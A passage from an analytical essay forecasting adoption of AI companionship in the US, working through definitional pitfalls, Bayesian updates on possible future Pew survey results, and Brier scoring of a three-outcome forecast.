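The easiest mistake is to change the definition partway through. Stanford HAI reports the panel's forecast as the share of adults who "will use an AI companion daily", but the panel was asked about people who say they use AI for companionship. That can include someone who talks to a smart speaker and has never thought of it as a companion. A reader who compared the forecast with downloads of companion apps would conclude that the forecast had failed badly.

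Stigma is easy to count twice. Online dating grew by two points a year while many people still looked down on it, so that rate already reflects an ordinary amount of stigma. Only the extra stigma attached to AI companions justifies a lower rate. General assistants are also easy to count twice. They have already helped to produce today's 7%, so they can justify faster growth from now on but not a higher starting value.

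Forecasters with better credentials aren't necessarily more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from an earlier tournament and found that subject experts and superforecasters performed equally well overall.

### Evidence that should move the forecast

The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of Pew's question in the same words. If Pew asks it again in early 2028, the result should still be about 4% on the no-growth path but near 7% on the online dating path, allowing for the question being closer to current use than to ever-use.

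If the answer is still 4%, the slower paths become more likely. In this illustration, that result is equally likely on the no-growth and slow paths, a fifth as likely on the online dating path and a twentieth as likely on the fast path. Multiplying the old weights by these relative likelihoods (1, 1, 0.2 and 0.05) gives 0.30, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.0075, which add up to 0.5375. Dividing each by that total gives new weights of 56%, 28%, 15% and 1%. If the answer is 7%, the relative likelihoods are 0.05, 0.2, 1 and 0.5, and the new weights are 3%, 6%, 77% and 14%.

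| New evidence | Niche | Partial | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Pew finds 4% again in early 2028 | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Pew finds 7% in early 2028 | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| A new random survey supports AP-NORC's 16%, so the starting value rises to 12% | 11% | 49% | 40% |
| The main general assistants stop offering companionship, so the pace adjustment falls from +20% to −20% | 32% | 50% | 18% |
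| Repeated polls show stigma falling as fast as it did for online dating, so the deduction for stigma goes | 28% | 37% | 35% |

These results are also for companionship in 2035. The last row shows that good evidence that the shame is fading would raise the chance of mass adoption by only three percentage points, because such evidence bears much more on how openly people will use AI companions than on how many will. A larger increase would require proof that falling stigma brings in new users, such as an experiment in which people become more willing to try a companion after learning that few others disapprove.

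News about a single company should change the forecast very little, unless the company runs one of the big AI assistants. A startling percentage from a new survey should not change it at all until someone has checked the question, the sample and whether the figure covers all adults or only AI users.

### Scoring the forecast

To score the forecast fairly, someone has to fix the survey question in advance. A suitable question would be "Have you ever used an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Replika, for companionship?" The survey should put it to a random sample of at least 2,000 American adults, including people who say they don't use chatbots, in the last three months of 2030 and again in 2035. A second question would replace "companionship" with "a romantic relationship". If nobody runs the survey, the forecast should count as unresolved, because settling it with the nearest available poll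 would repeat the trouble Metaculus had with romantic AI.

The Brier score suits a forecast with three possible outcomes. It is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and its result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. If companionship is in the partial range in 2030, the illustrative forecast scores (0.37)² + (0.54 − 1)² + (0.08)² = 0.35. It scores 0.69 for niche adoption and 1.27 for mass adoption.

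Giving each outcome one chance in three always scores 0.67, which is a useful benchmark. For 2035, the illustrative forecast scores 0.56 if adoption is partial, 0.70 if it is mass and 0.76 if it is niche, so it beats the benchmark only in the partial case. With no trend data and nine years to go, the forecast is only slightly better than equal odds. An advocate who gives 90% to mass adoption and 10% to partial would score 0.02 if right but 1.62 if adoption were partial, as would a sceptic who gives 90% to niche adoption and 10% to partial.
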